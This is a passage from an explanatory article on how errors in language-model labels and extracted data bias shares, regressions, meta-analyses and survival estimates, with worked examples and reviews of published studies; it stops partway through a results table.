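# Drawing valid scientific conclusions from data labelled by language models

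## What does it mean to treat a language model's labels as data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can put a text in a category, give it a score or extract a fact from it. Researchers in political science, economics, medicine and computer science use them to label thousands or millions of texts, then run statistics on the output. A politician's tweet becomes a 1 or a 0 in a spreadsheet column, and researchers analyze that number as though someone had observed it. But the model labels some texts wrongly, and these errors affect every average and regression that uses the column.

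Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 separate measurement tasks. The model annotated or coded data in 47 of these tasks, and the researchers most often used the resulting numbers in their main analysis.

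### From texts to a number

A study of this kind starts with a collection of items to label, such as comments, bills, clinical notes or a chatbot's answers. The researchers then define the concept they want to measure and write a codebook, which contains the rules for assigning texts to categories. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example from education research, where the concept is how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0 because it explains none of its terms. The goal scores 1 if the student adds which tutorial and says they will prepare by reading "all the materials", and 2 if the student names the five assigned articles. Many researchers never write rules like these. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers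 named the concept in a word or a short phrase and left the rest to the model.

Next, the researchers turn the codebook into a prompt, the written instruction that goes to the model with each item, and collect a model label for every item. Finally, they use the labels to calculate a share, compare groups or run a regression, which gives an uncorrected estimate. *AI/ML Generated Regressors* (2026), a set of econometrics lecture notes, describes this as a "two-step" practice, in which an algorithm produces a variable and the researcher uses it in the analysis as if it were the true one.

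Törnberg and Chueri (2025) followed this workflow in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* to find out whether politicians have become ruder. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score about 13.8 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries, from 0 for civil to 3 for extremely uncivil. The share of tweets scoring 2 or 3, which they counted as severe, rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022. They then ran a regression to see which kinds of party post such tweets.

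In medicine the items are often clinical notes. Doctors seldom record in a standard form why a patient stopped taking a drug. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to process about 51,000 free-text notes. The model extracted the stated reason and assigned it to one of seven categories, such as adverse reactions or treatment inefficacy. It found 233 cases in which a patient stopped a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and classified 163 of them (70%) as due to adverse reactions. For diabetes drugs, it classified 280 of 625 cases (45%) this way.

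AI developers use the same method to grade AI systems. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests how many facts a model can recall without looking anything up. The model answers 1,000 short questions, and GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a key and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score comes from the counts of those labels.

### The number a study is after

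Researchers need a standard to call a model's label wrong. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) use the procedure that researchers would choose if time and money were no constraint, which usually means careful reading by the researchers themselves or by an expert. The label this procedure gives an item is its reference label. The target quantity is the number the researchers would get if every item had a reference label. For Törnberg and Chueri, it is the share of the 13.8 million tweets that trained coders would label severe if they could read them all.

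The target therefore depends on the codebook. OpenAI's original grading instructions for the factual questions required a numerical answer to match the key to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into the key. One model had answered that 8,333 UN volunteers served in 2019, and its grade changed from incorrect to correct because the new range around the key of 8,282 included that number. On the same 1,073 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a score of 56.5 to 58.4. Both scores may be accurate, since they measure slightly different things.

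Reference labels are too expensive to collect for every item, so careful researchers collect them for some. The items that have both a model label and a reference label form the validation sample. Törnberg and Chueri had four trained coders label 1,195 tweets without seeing the model's scores, and the Estonian team had medical experts review 100 random cases for each drug group. For eight of the 50 tasks in the journal survey, the researchers reported no check of any kind. An estimate that uses only the reference labels in a validation sample is a human-only estimate. It does not depend on the model, but it is imprecise because the sample is small.

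Some concepts are so contested that researchers cannot say what a correct label would be. They could then define the model's output as the thing they are studying, which makes the uncorrected estimate right by definition. Ludwig and colleagues see little gain in this, because the finding would only describe what one model produces under one prompt. If another model gave the opposite answer, it would be unclear what anyone had learned.

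### Right labels and right conclusions

Comparing model labels with reference labels on a yes-or-no question gives a two-by-two table. The numbers below come from *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing that uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20% of whom have the disease. Here, comments replace people and incivility replaces disease.

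| | Reference label: uncivil | Reference label: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label: uncivil | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Model label: civil | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the model labels positive, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The terms come from medical testing but also apply to AI grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines a grading model's sensitivity as the rate at which it passes answers that humans judge correct.

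More accurate labels can give a worse estimate. The model in the table gets 80 of the 1,000 comments wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. But the 40 uncivil comments it misses and the 40 civil comments it wrongly flags cancel out, so it labels the correct number of comments uncivil, 200, and its estimate of the uncivil share, 20%, is exactly right. A model with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag only 8 comments. Its accuracy would rise to 95.2%, but its estimate of the uncivil share would fall to 16.8%.

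So researchers have to check separately whether individual labels are right and whether the conclusion about the whole collection is right. The conclusion depends on whether the errors are biased, meaning that they consistently lean in one direction. Labelling more items averages out random noise but does not reduce bias. Language models' errors are often biased. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that ambiguous concepts, surrounding context and cues about prestige all shifted a model's annotations, by amounts too large and systematic to be random noise.

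In the tweet study, the model caught 65% of the tweets that human coders called severe, and the coders agreed with 84% of its flags. If those rates held across the whole corpus, the model would have flagged about 77 tweets for every 100 severe ones. The published levels would then be too low, but the reported doubling could still be right if the rates stayed the same from 2017 to 2022. In medicine, the missed cases can be the ones that matter most. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, a review, warns that extraction errors can hide uncommon adverse events even when the aggregate results look accurate.

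### Confidence intervals and regression coefficients

Even with perfect labels, an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, intervals built this way contain the target quantity. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct.

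When a study uses model labels as data, one of those assumptions is that the labels are right. Suppose the better model from the example labels 100,000 comments drawn at random from a collection in which 20% are uncivil. The usual formula gives an interval of roughly 16.6% to 17.0%. Nearly every repetition would give a similar interval that misses 20%, so coverage is close to zero. Labelling more comments would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that evaluations graded by language models typically report a single figure with no measure of uncertainty.

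Many researchers are more interested in a relationship than in a share, and they estimate it with a regression. Suppose a researcher labels each bill in the US Congress 1 if it concerns health and 0 if it does not, and regresses the label on whether a Democrat sponsored the bill. The coefficient is the share of health bills among Democrats' bills minus the share among everyone else's. A coefficient of 0.05 would mean that the share is five percentage points higher among Democrats' bills. If the regression includes other variables, the coefficient is the difference between Democrats' bills and other bills that are alike on those variables. Some researchers report an odds ratio instead, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Törnberg and Chueri's odds ratio for populism is 1.46, with an interval of 1.29 to 1.65, which means that a party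 one standard deviation more populist than another has 46% higher odds of a severe tweet.

A coefficient compares groups, so differential error can bias it. Differential error is labelling error whose rate or direction varies with another variable in the analysis. If GPT-4.1 recognised populists' insults more readily than other politicians' insults, part of that 46% would come from GPT-4.1's labelling errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling errors can bias the later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are right.

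Törnberg and Chueri tried to guard against this danger by giving the model only the text of each tweet, with no party or country attached, and they checked the validation sample for uneven errors. On tweets from radical-right and highly populist parties, the model tended to err by missing incivility, which would make the populism effect look too small. They concede that they cannot prove the errors are even. Their sample averages fewer than five tweets for each of the 243 parties, so it can reveal only coarse differences.

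### Estimation and prediction

Everything so far concerns estimation, where a researcher measures a concept in texts to learn a share or a relationship. Ludwig and colleagues separate this from prediction, where the researcher uses texts to forecast another outcome, such as whether a bill will pass, and wants to know how good the forecasts are. The threat to a prediction study is training leakage, which means that the model's training data may have included the test cases and their outcomes.

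To look for leakage, they took 10,000 congressional bills from 1973 to 2016 and asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to complete each bill's description from its first half. It reproduced 344 of them exactly, and still reproduced 330 when told to disregard anything after the bill's introduction. These exact completions are better evidence of leakage than GPT-4o's predictions of whether each bill passed the House. The predictions were correct for 91.2% of the bills, but only 7.4% passed, so always predicting failure would have been correct for 92.6%.

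In a prediction study, researchers can guard against leakage by testing the model on documents that appeared after its developer published its weights, or on confidential records that never entered a public corpus. In an estimation study, leakage is not a problem when researchers label a whole collection or a random sample of it, but they still need a validation sample to correct for labelling errors. Everything that follows is about estimation.

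### The problem before language models

Researchers dealt with errors in measured variables long before they had language models. People misreport their earnings in surveys, and in the early 1990s economists compared survey answers with official and company records to see how much the errors distorted their results. Ludwig and colleagues trace the case for validation samples to that work. Doctors have long judged diagnostic tests in the same way. *Biostatistics* reports that an old blood-sugar test was positive for 56 of 70 diabetic patients (a sensitivity of 80%) and negative for 461 of 510 healthy people (a specificity of 90%). Drug-safety researchers identify illnesses from insurance claims using rules they know to be imperfect. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with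 20 such published rules for that disease.

Machine learning brought the problem to new kinds of data. *AI/ML Generated Regressors* describes an Indian experiment that paid villagers not to burn their crops, using satellite images instead of inspections. Using the satellite labels uncorrected gave an effect of 7.9 percentage points (standard error 4.1), and a corrected analysis gave 14.8 (standard error 8.4), so both estimates are uncertain. For text, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) traces work since 2020 on how classification errors affect regressions. Two of the main correction methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, date from 2023, and both combine many machine labels with a small set of human ones.

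Language models have changed the scale of the problem by making labels cheaper and faster to produce. In *Large Language Models can Identify the Presence of MASH*, a study of liver patients' records, extracting one variable from one clinical note cost about 1.2 cents with GPT-4o, and the models processed more than 1,000 notes an hour, compared with 20 by hand. Researchers also have far more choices. A labelling configuration is the combination of model, prompt, settings and output rules, and a team can try dozens in an afternoon. When Ludwig and colleagues ran five models with nine prompts each on the same financial headlines, the estimated link between good news and stock returns varied in size and even in direction.

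The errors are also harder to understand. Desai and colleagues point out that researchers don't understand the exact biases of these models or how a prompt's wording affects their performance. A commercial model can also change without notice, as Fang and colleagues warn, so the error rates a team measures in spring may not apply to the labels it collects in autumn.

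## How do labelling errors change the result?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether comments are more hostile on platform A or platform B. She randomly samples 5,000 comments from each, and a language model labels each comment as hostile or civil. Trained coders who read every comment on both platforms would call 20% hostile on each, so the platforms do not actually differ. The model's sensitivity is 0.90 on both platforms, meaning it correctly labels 90% of hostile comments. Its specificity is 0.95 on A but 0.90 on B, perhaps because people on B tease each other in slang that the model mislabels as hostile.

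| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Civil comments | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hostile comments that the model flags | 900 | 900 |
| Civil comments that the model flags | 200 | 400 |
| Reported hostile share | 22% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The uncorrected estimate is a gap of four percentage points, all of which comes from the 200 extra civil comments that the model flags on B. The usual formula for two independent shares gives the gap a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 5,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 5,000), or about 0.85 percentage points. The false gap is therefore about 4.7 standard errors, and researchers usually treat anything beyond two as significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points.

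Labelling more comments makes the confidence interval more likely to miss the true value, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comments while the four-point bias stays the same.

| Comments per platform | Standard error of the gap | False gap, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 0.85 points | 4.7 | 0.3% |
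| 50,000 | 0.27 points | 14.8 | 0% |

She would report a false difference about a third of the time with 500 comments per platform, and almost always with 5,000.

### Bias in a share

The reported shares in the example follow from a formula that holds for any yes-or-no label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it for the grading of AI systems, where the share is the proportion of correct answers:

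observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The model flags 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22 of comments on platform A and 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26 on platform B. In each sum, the first product is the share of comments that are hostile and correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are civil and wrongly flagged.

The bias is the estimated share minus the true share. It equals the share of items that are false positives minus the share that are misses. On A, false positives make up 4% of all comments and misses 2%, so the estimate is two points too high. On B, the figures are 8% and 2%, so the estimate is six points too high.

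The bias also depends on how common the category is. With A's error rates, false positives and misses cancel when a third of the comments are hostile. The model overstates hostility when the true share is lower than that and understates it when the share is higher. The problem is most severe for rare categories. If only 1% of A's comments were hostile, the model would report 5.9%, and about 85% of its flags would be wrong. A researcher counting something rare, such as death threats, therefore needs a specificity very close to 1, because high sensitivity will not make up for false positives.

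Even stable error rates make a trend look smaller than it is. If the true share on B rose from 20% to 30%, the reported share would rise from 26% to 34%, which is eight points instead of ten. The errors multiply every true change by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.80 on B and 0.85 on A. A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share, though this correction has its own problems.

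### When the label is the outcome

Comparing the platforms amounts to a regression in which the label is the outcome and the platform is the explanatory variable. To see what labelling errors do to the coefficient, write each model label as the reference label plus an error. The error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. A linear regression on a sum gives the sum of the two separate regressions, so, as Ludwig and colleagues set out:

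uncorrected coefficient = target coefficient + coefficient from regressing the error on the same explanatory variables

In the example, the average error is (200 − 100) / 5,000 = +0.02 on A and (400 − 100) / 5,000 = +0.06 on B. Regressing the error on the platform gives the difference, 0.04. The target coefficient is zero, so the uncorrected coefficient is due entirely to labelling error.

The formula contains no term for the overall number of errors. If the model's specificity on A fell to 0.90, the same as on B, its accuracy on A would drop from 94% to 90%, and both platforms would show a hostile share of 26%. That share would be too high, but the false gap would disappear, so the researcher would reach the right answer with less accurate labels. The gap in the original example came from differential error, meaning that the model's specificity varied with the platform, which was the variable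 under study.

Any feature of the text that differs between groups can produce differential error. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) imagines a study of a new antibiotic, in which a model reads patients' records for an adverse event and a researcher relates its labels to the drug and the time spent in hospital. The estimates are unbiased only if the model's errors average zero at every combination of those variables. (A constant average error would do for the coefficients, since it moves only the intercept.)

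Labelling errors can create a false difference between groups if the model makes more errors in one group than in the other. Suppose 10% of patients have the event whichever drug they take, but doctors describe reactions to the new drug more explicitly because it is new. The model might then catch 90% of the events among patients on the new drug and 70% among the others. With a specificity of 0.99 in both groups, it would report rates of 9.9% and 7.9%, and the new drug would seem to raise the risk by a quarter. Differences in time in hospital could also distort the result, because longer stays produce longer notes, which give the model more chances to flag an event that never happened.

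Removing names and group identities from the prompt, as Törnberg and Chueri did with party and country, stops the model from using them directly, but the slang and the doctors' more explicit notes remain because they are part of the text being labelled.

### When the label is an explanatory variable

Researchers often want to know how the thing the model labels affects something else. Suppose a researcher asks whether hostile comments on platform B draw more replies. Civil comments get 5 replies on average and hostile ones get 15, so the true effect is 10 more replies.

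The model flags 1,300 comments on B, of which 900 (69%) are hostile, and leaves 3,700 unflagged, of which 100 (2.7%) are hostile. If the errors are unrelated to the number of replies, the civil comments in the flagged group pull its average down to 11.9 replies, while the unflagged group averages 5.3. The regression therefore estimates an effect of about 6.7, a third less than the true one. The estimate shrinks towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. It equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between the hostile shares of the flagged and unflagged groups, here 0.69 − 0.03. On platform A, the same true effect would be estimated as 7.9.

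When a label marks a treatment, false positives contaminate the flagged group and misses contaminate the unflagged group, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains. A researcher can measure false positives by reading a sample of the flagged group. Misses are much harder to find because the unflagged group is usually far larger. On platform B, 100 random flagged comments would include about 31 false positives, while 100 random unflagged comments would include about three misses.

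A researcher who finds an effect despite attenuation can argue that the true effect must be larger, but only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose instead that the model tends to flag civil comments on heated topics, which draw many replies. The next table changes only the average number of replies to the 400 civil comments that the model wrongly flags. Civil comments as a whole still average 5 replies, and hostile ones 15.

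| Average replies to wrongly flagged comments | Estimated effect of hostility (true effect: 10) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 12.9 |

The model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are identical in all three rows. If the true effect is small, the estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, if hostile comments drew only one more reply than civil ones, the case in the top row would give an estimate of −0.6. Ludwig and colleagues' formula for this kind of regression has a separate term for each problem. The first is the true effect multiplied by the shrinkage factor, and the second is the relationship between the labels and the part of the outcome that the true category does not explain.

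Errors in one explanatory variable can also bias the estimated effects of the others. Suppose that 10% of comments are hostile on platform A and 30% on platform B, that a hostile comment draws ten extra replies on either platform, and that the platform itself has no effect. A researcher who controls for true hostility will find no platform effect. If she instead controls for a model's label with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, she will estimate that being on B adds about one reply per comment. Controlling for the label removes only part of the difference in hostility between the platforms, so the estimated platform effect includes the effect of the remaining difference.

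A further source of attenuation appears when researchers turn many labels into an index. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, start with a measure of uncertainty about economic policy. Economists count the share of newspaper articles each month that contain certain terms, then relate it to employment or investment. Each month's share comes from a limited number of articles, so it differs by chance from the underlying rate. The regression coefficient shrinks by this factor:

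variance of the true rate / (variance of the true rate + variance of the sampling noise)

If the true rate averages 10% and typically varies by two percentage points from month to month, the coefficient is about 82% of its true size with 1,000 articles a month. With 100 articles a month, it is about 31%, even if every article is labelled correctly.

Battaglia and colleagues show that in their setting, using an estimated explanatory variable centres the confidence intervals on the wrong value, although the usual standard errors are fine. Economists have long known that such variables can cause problems, but they have mostly worried about the standard errors.

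Battaglia and colleagues also studied a large set of online job postings, in which a classifier built on a language model had marked the jobs that allowed remote work. The classifier was trained on thousands of human labels and was highly accurate. They regressed wages on its labels separately for each occupation, and the results suggested that remote jobs paid more. But most of these uncorrected estimates fell outside the confidence intervals they calculated after correcting for misclassification.

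### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible bias, but a fairly accurate model can still produce a bias large enough to matter. In the platform example, the model mislabels 6% of comments on A and 10% on B. If all the errors on A were misses and all those on B were false positives, the reported gap would be +16 points. If the error types were reversed, it would be −16 points. Given only these error rates, the reported gap could be anywhere from −16 to +16 points, including the correct answer of zero.

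Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that if a model's label is never further than δ from the reference label on any item, the resulting error in the equations that define the estimate is at most a fixed multiple of δ. But some models that meet this guarantee make errors that are correlated with the variables in the analysis, and these errors bias the estimate. For example, a model's hostility scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, might always be within 5 points of the coders' scores. If the model scored every comment on B five points too high and every comment on A five points too low, the difference between the platforms' averages would be off by 10 points.

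Their main result on estimation follows from this. Researchers can safely use uncorrected labels for every question and every collection only if the model reproduces the reference label exactly on every item. A single study requires much less, only that the errors be unrelated to its own variables, but researchers cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether this holds.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, which introduced design-based supervised learning, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study that ignores labelling errors by running a logistic regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The bias was substantial, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. They were responding to several earlier papers that had judged language models' labels accurate enough to use without correction for at least some tasks. They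 point out that effects in social science are generally small, so even a low error rate can overturn a conclusion.

The 40% figure comes from one simulated set-up, and other set-ups give different figures. In the platform example, labels that are 94% and 90% accurate give a coverage of 0.3%, but the same model would give the correct coverage for the gap if the specificities were equal. Experiments on real collections are needed to show how often real studies end up near either extreme.

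Larger studies also need more accurate labels. If a researcher will accept coverage of about 92% instead of 95%, the false gap can be at most half a standard error. With 5,000 comments per platform, that is about 0.4 percentage points, so the model's specificity may differ between the platforms by up to about half a point. With 500,000, it may differ by only about a twentieth of a point. Battaglia and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory that uncorrected inference is valid only if measurement error shrinks faster than sampling error as the data grow. A model that makes errors half as often therefore does not help if researchers use it to label a hundred times as much text.

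### Errors in extracted data

When a language model extracts facts from documents, it can make kinds of mistakes that are impossible with yes-or-no labels. It can leave a field blank, invent a value, attach a number to the wrong group or skip a whole record.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, counted these errors in 58 reports of medical trials, taken from six published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). In April 2025 the team ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini with several prompting strategies and compared the output with data that trained staff had extracted. Of the errors, 87.8% were missing fields, 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group of 17 people recorded as 32, 1.2% were answers that were too vague, and 0.7% were wrong units. The models did worst on the statistical results that a meta-analysis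 needs, finding between 21% and 76% of them depending on the model and the prompt. Newer models would probably miss fewer, and in this experiment a prompt tailored to the medical field raised the share of information found by about 15 percentage points on average.

Missing and invented facts have different effects, so their relative frequency matters. Suppose 20% of patients die on one treatment and 10% on another, and the model misses a tenth of the deaths in both groups. The dataset will show 18% and 9%. The difference falls from ten percentage points to nine, but the first treatment still looks twice as deadly. Now suppose the model also invents a death for 5% of the survivors. The dataset will show 22% and 13.5%, and the first treatment will look only 1.6 times as deadly. Omissions therefore distort a ratio less than inventions do, provided the model misses the same share of deaths in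 each group.

Models often miss some kinds of result more than others. A trial report may give full numbers for a significant result and mention a non-significant one only in passing. If the model finds the first and misses the second, a meta-analysis built on its output will overstate the effect, even though every number in the dataset is correct.

Errors in units are rare but can be enormous. A wrong yes-or-no label changes the total by one, while a wrong unit can change a value a hundredfold. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, studied papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. To calculate the outcome, the land-equivalent ratio, researchers divide each crop's yield in the mixed field by its yield when grown alone, then add the two results. A total above 1 means that mixing uses land more efficiently.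 Suppose a true ratio is 1.2, with 0.6 from each crop, and the model takes one mixed-field yield in grams per square metre and the matching sole-crop yield in tonnes per hectare. That crop's 0.6 becomes 60. In a dataset of 746 records, the size of the human-made original, this one mistake would raise the average ratio from 1.20 to 1.28.

Small errors in dates can change the result because analysts subtract dates from each other. If the model records a cancer's progression a week too early, the date may fall before treatment started, and the analyst may drop the patient or assign the event to the previous drug. A date that is wrong by a few days out of several years would seem nearly correct in most accuracy checks.

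A model can also extract every number correctly but attach some to the wrong variables or analyses. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested models on queries of increasing complexity. The models did moderately well when a query concerned a single property of a study. When they had to link the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size, they almost never got the complete set right. They swapped the roles of variables, assigned numbers to the wrong analysis and merged separate results from crowded passages. These small errors grew when Tan and D'Souza combined the records, which made the statistics for the whole literature unreliable.

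Omissions are hardest to notice when they leave whole cases out of the dataset. Suppose 1,000 patients have an illness, half of them mildly and half severely. After five years, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones are alive, so the true survival rate is 60%. A model searches the hospital's notes for patients with the illness. It finds 90% of the severe cases, whose doctors wrote about it at length, and 60% of the mild ones. The resulting dataset has 450 severe and 300 mild cases, and its survival rate is 56%. Every patient in it has the illness and every field is correct, so a researcher who checks only the patients in the dataset will not find the error.

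### From extraction errors to published estimates

Lu and colleagues traced the effect of extraction errors on a regression. They started with a published meta-analysis of 100 intercropping papers, which found that mixed crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. They could match 90 of the papers to the original human-made records. Six open-weight models then extracted the data from those papers in three ways: with a single direct prompt, in two stages, and with a team of AI agents. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes wrong, invented and missing values, the best combination of model and method averaged 0.577.

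The team then ran the original regression on each extracted dataset. The human-made records for the same 90 papers gave a slope of 0.290, with an interval from 0.166 to 0.413. With the direct prompt, all six models' data gave a positive slope, and five of the six slopes were significantly above zero, so the direction of the relationship was right. The size was less reliable, and most estimates were too large. Qwen3.6-27B came closest, at 0.295, but this looks like luck, because its interval included zero and the direct prompt had produced usable output for only 48 of the 90 papers.

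In the human-made data, the slope was about 0.211 for all 100 papers but 0.290 for the 90 that Lu and colleagues could match. A model that drops papers can therefore distort the result substantially, even if every value it extracts is correct. The multi-agent system also added records that did not exist. In a small sample that the team checked by hand, it produced fifteen records for a paper that contained two, and none for two other papers.

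The results from clinical records are more encouraging. Much of the evidence comes from Flatiron Health, a US company that builds research datasets from cancer patients' records. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reported on a Flatiron study of 14 cancer types. A Claude-based model and trained human readers each extracted the dates on which patients' cancers had progressed. The two sets of dates gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without progression.

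Flatiron has also proposed VALID, a general procedure for checking such data, described in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Analysts compare each extracted variable with the work of human experts, check automatically for implausible or contradictory records, and run the same analysis on both the model's data and a human-made or external dataset. They can also break the accuracy figures down by demographic group to look directly for differential error.

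In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...* (2026), Ward, Qian and colleagues applied VALID to Flatiron's records. The models selected the patients, 373,524 people with prostate cancer, as well as extracting their data. For each variable, two people independently read the records of 349 to 500 patients. The team compared the models with human readers on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity). The models scored about 2% lower on the diagnosis and its date, and 0.5% lower on whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

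The team then compared survival in the new dataset with survival in an older one that people had compiled by hand.

| Patients with advanced, hormone-resistant cancer | Median survival, model-made data | Median survival, human-made data |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone-pathway drugs as first treatment | 25.3 months (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 months (23.7–25.1) |
| PARP inhibitors as second treatment | 15.8 months (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 months (14.5–17.8) |

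Ward and colleagues call the results similar, and the 0.9-month difference in the first row is small for most purposes. But the intervals in that row barely overlap, so chance is not an obvious explanation. The models may have picked somewhat different patients, or they may have got dates or treatments wrong. The comparison cannot separate these causes. Ward and colleagues all work for Flatiron, which has an interest in the answer.

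Other clinical studies have different limits. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed the records of 1,734 breast cancer patients while doctors reviewed those of 1,366 others, so any difference between the two datasets could come from the patients. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* used synthetic patient letters, so the true answers were known. For 80 invented leukaemia patients, the model extracted 99.7% of the data correctly, and the survival curves nearly matched the true ones. The researchers then planted a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a gap in each of 40 letters. The typing errors did not reduce performance, but the contradictions and especially the gaps, both common in real medical records, reduced it substantially.

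Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, argues that matching survival curves is too weak a test. A survival curve describes one group of patients, but medical researchers more often want to compare treatments while adjusting for age, stage and other variables. Extraction errors in those variables can interact. Researchers usually make these comparisons with Cox regression, which estimates how each variable changes the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among patients who have not yet had it.

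Sondhi simulated studies of 1,500 patients with four extracted variables. Errors in these variables tended to occur in the same patients. One yes-or-no variable was 84% accurate. It truly cut the hazard by about 30%, but the uncorrected estimates averaged a cut of about 20%, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect only half the time. For another yes-or-no variable, which was 76% accurate, the intervals contained the true effect 3.8% of the time.

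The problem with accuracy scores is even clearer for the two numerical variables. The extracted values explained 70% of the variation in one and 77% in the other, which most people would call similar quality, yet coverage was 3.6% for the first and 94.4% for the second. The second variable's coverage was high by luck. Noise in its own values pulled its coefficient towards zero, while the errors it shared with the first variable pushed it the other way, and the two biases almost cancelled.

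These errors are simulated, and a real extraction system may behave better. But Sondhi's objection to VALID does not depend on the simulation, because two systems with the same precision, recall and F1 score can bias a Cox regression by different amounts. The replies table showed the same problem, with three different effects at the same accuracy. Repeating an analysis on human-made data tests the estimate itself, but only for the analysis the company chose to repeat. Someone using the prostate data to compare two drugs, adjusting for how far the cancer has spread, would need to check that comparison separately, because the survival medians do not test it.

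## How often do uncorrected model labels lead to wrong conclusions?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of conclusions drawn from uncorrected model labels. They had 18 language models label texts that people had already labelled, covering 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with the models' 13 million labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and half with the smallest.

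### How the test worked

The texts include tweets, news articles, party manifestos and essays in which British eleven-year-olds imagined their lives at 25. Each hypothesis is about whether a category is more common in one of two groups within a dataset. For example, one is about whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and another is about whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than other tweets to present content moderation as a problem.

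For each hypothesis, the team ran a logistic regression on the human labels and noted whether the difference was significant, meaning that its p value was below 0.05. (The p value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ.) They used this result as the reference and repeated the regression with the labels from each configuration. Every task had at least five prompts, so the team could test a hypothesis with 90 or more combinations of model and prompt.

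A model's labels can lead to four kinds of error, which statisticians call Type I, II, S and M.

| Error | With human labels | With model labels |
|---|---|---|
| False finding (Type I) | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Missed finding (Type II) | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reversal (Type S) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
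| Wrong size (Type M) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the same direction, but larger or smaller |

The study's overall measure of risk combines the first three:

risk = (rate of false findings + rate of missed findings + rate of reversals) / 2

The rate of false findings is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two rates are shares of those for which they showed one. Dividing by two weights the two groups equally. The result is the chance that a researcher who picks one of the reasonable prompts at random reaches a wrong conclusion.

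### What went wrong, and how often

In the table below, the number at the end of each Llama model's name is how many billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has. The last row shows the results when the team assigned labels at random.

| | Overall risk | False findings | Missed findings | Reversals | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
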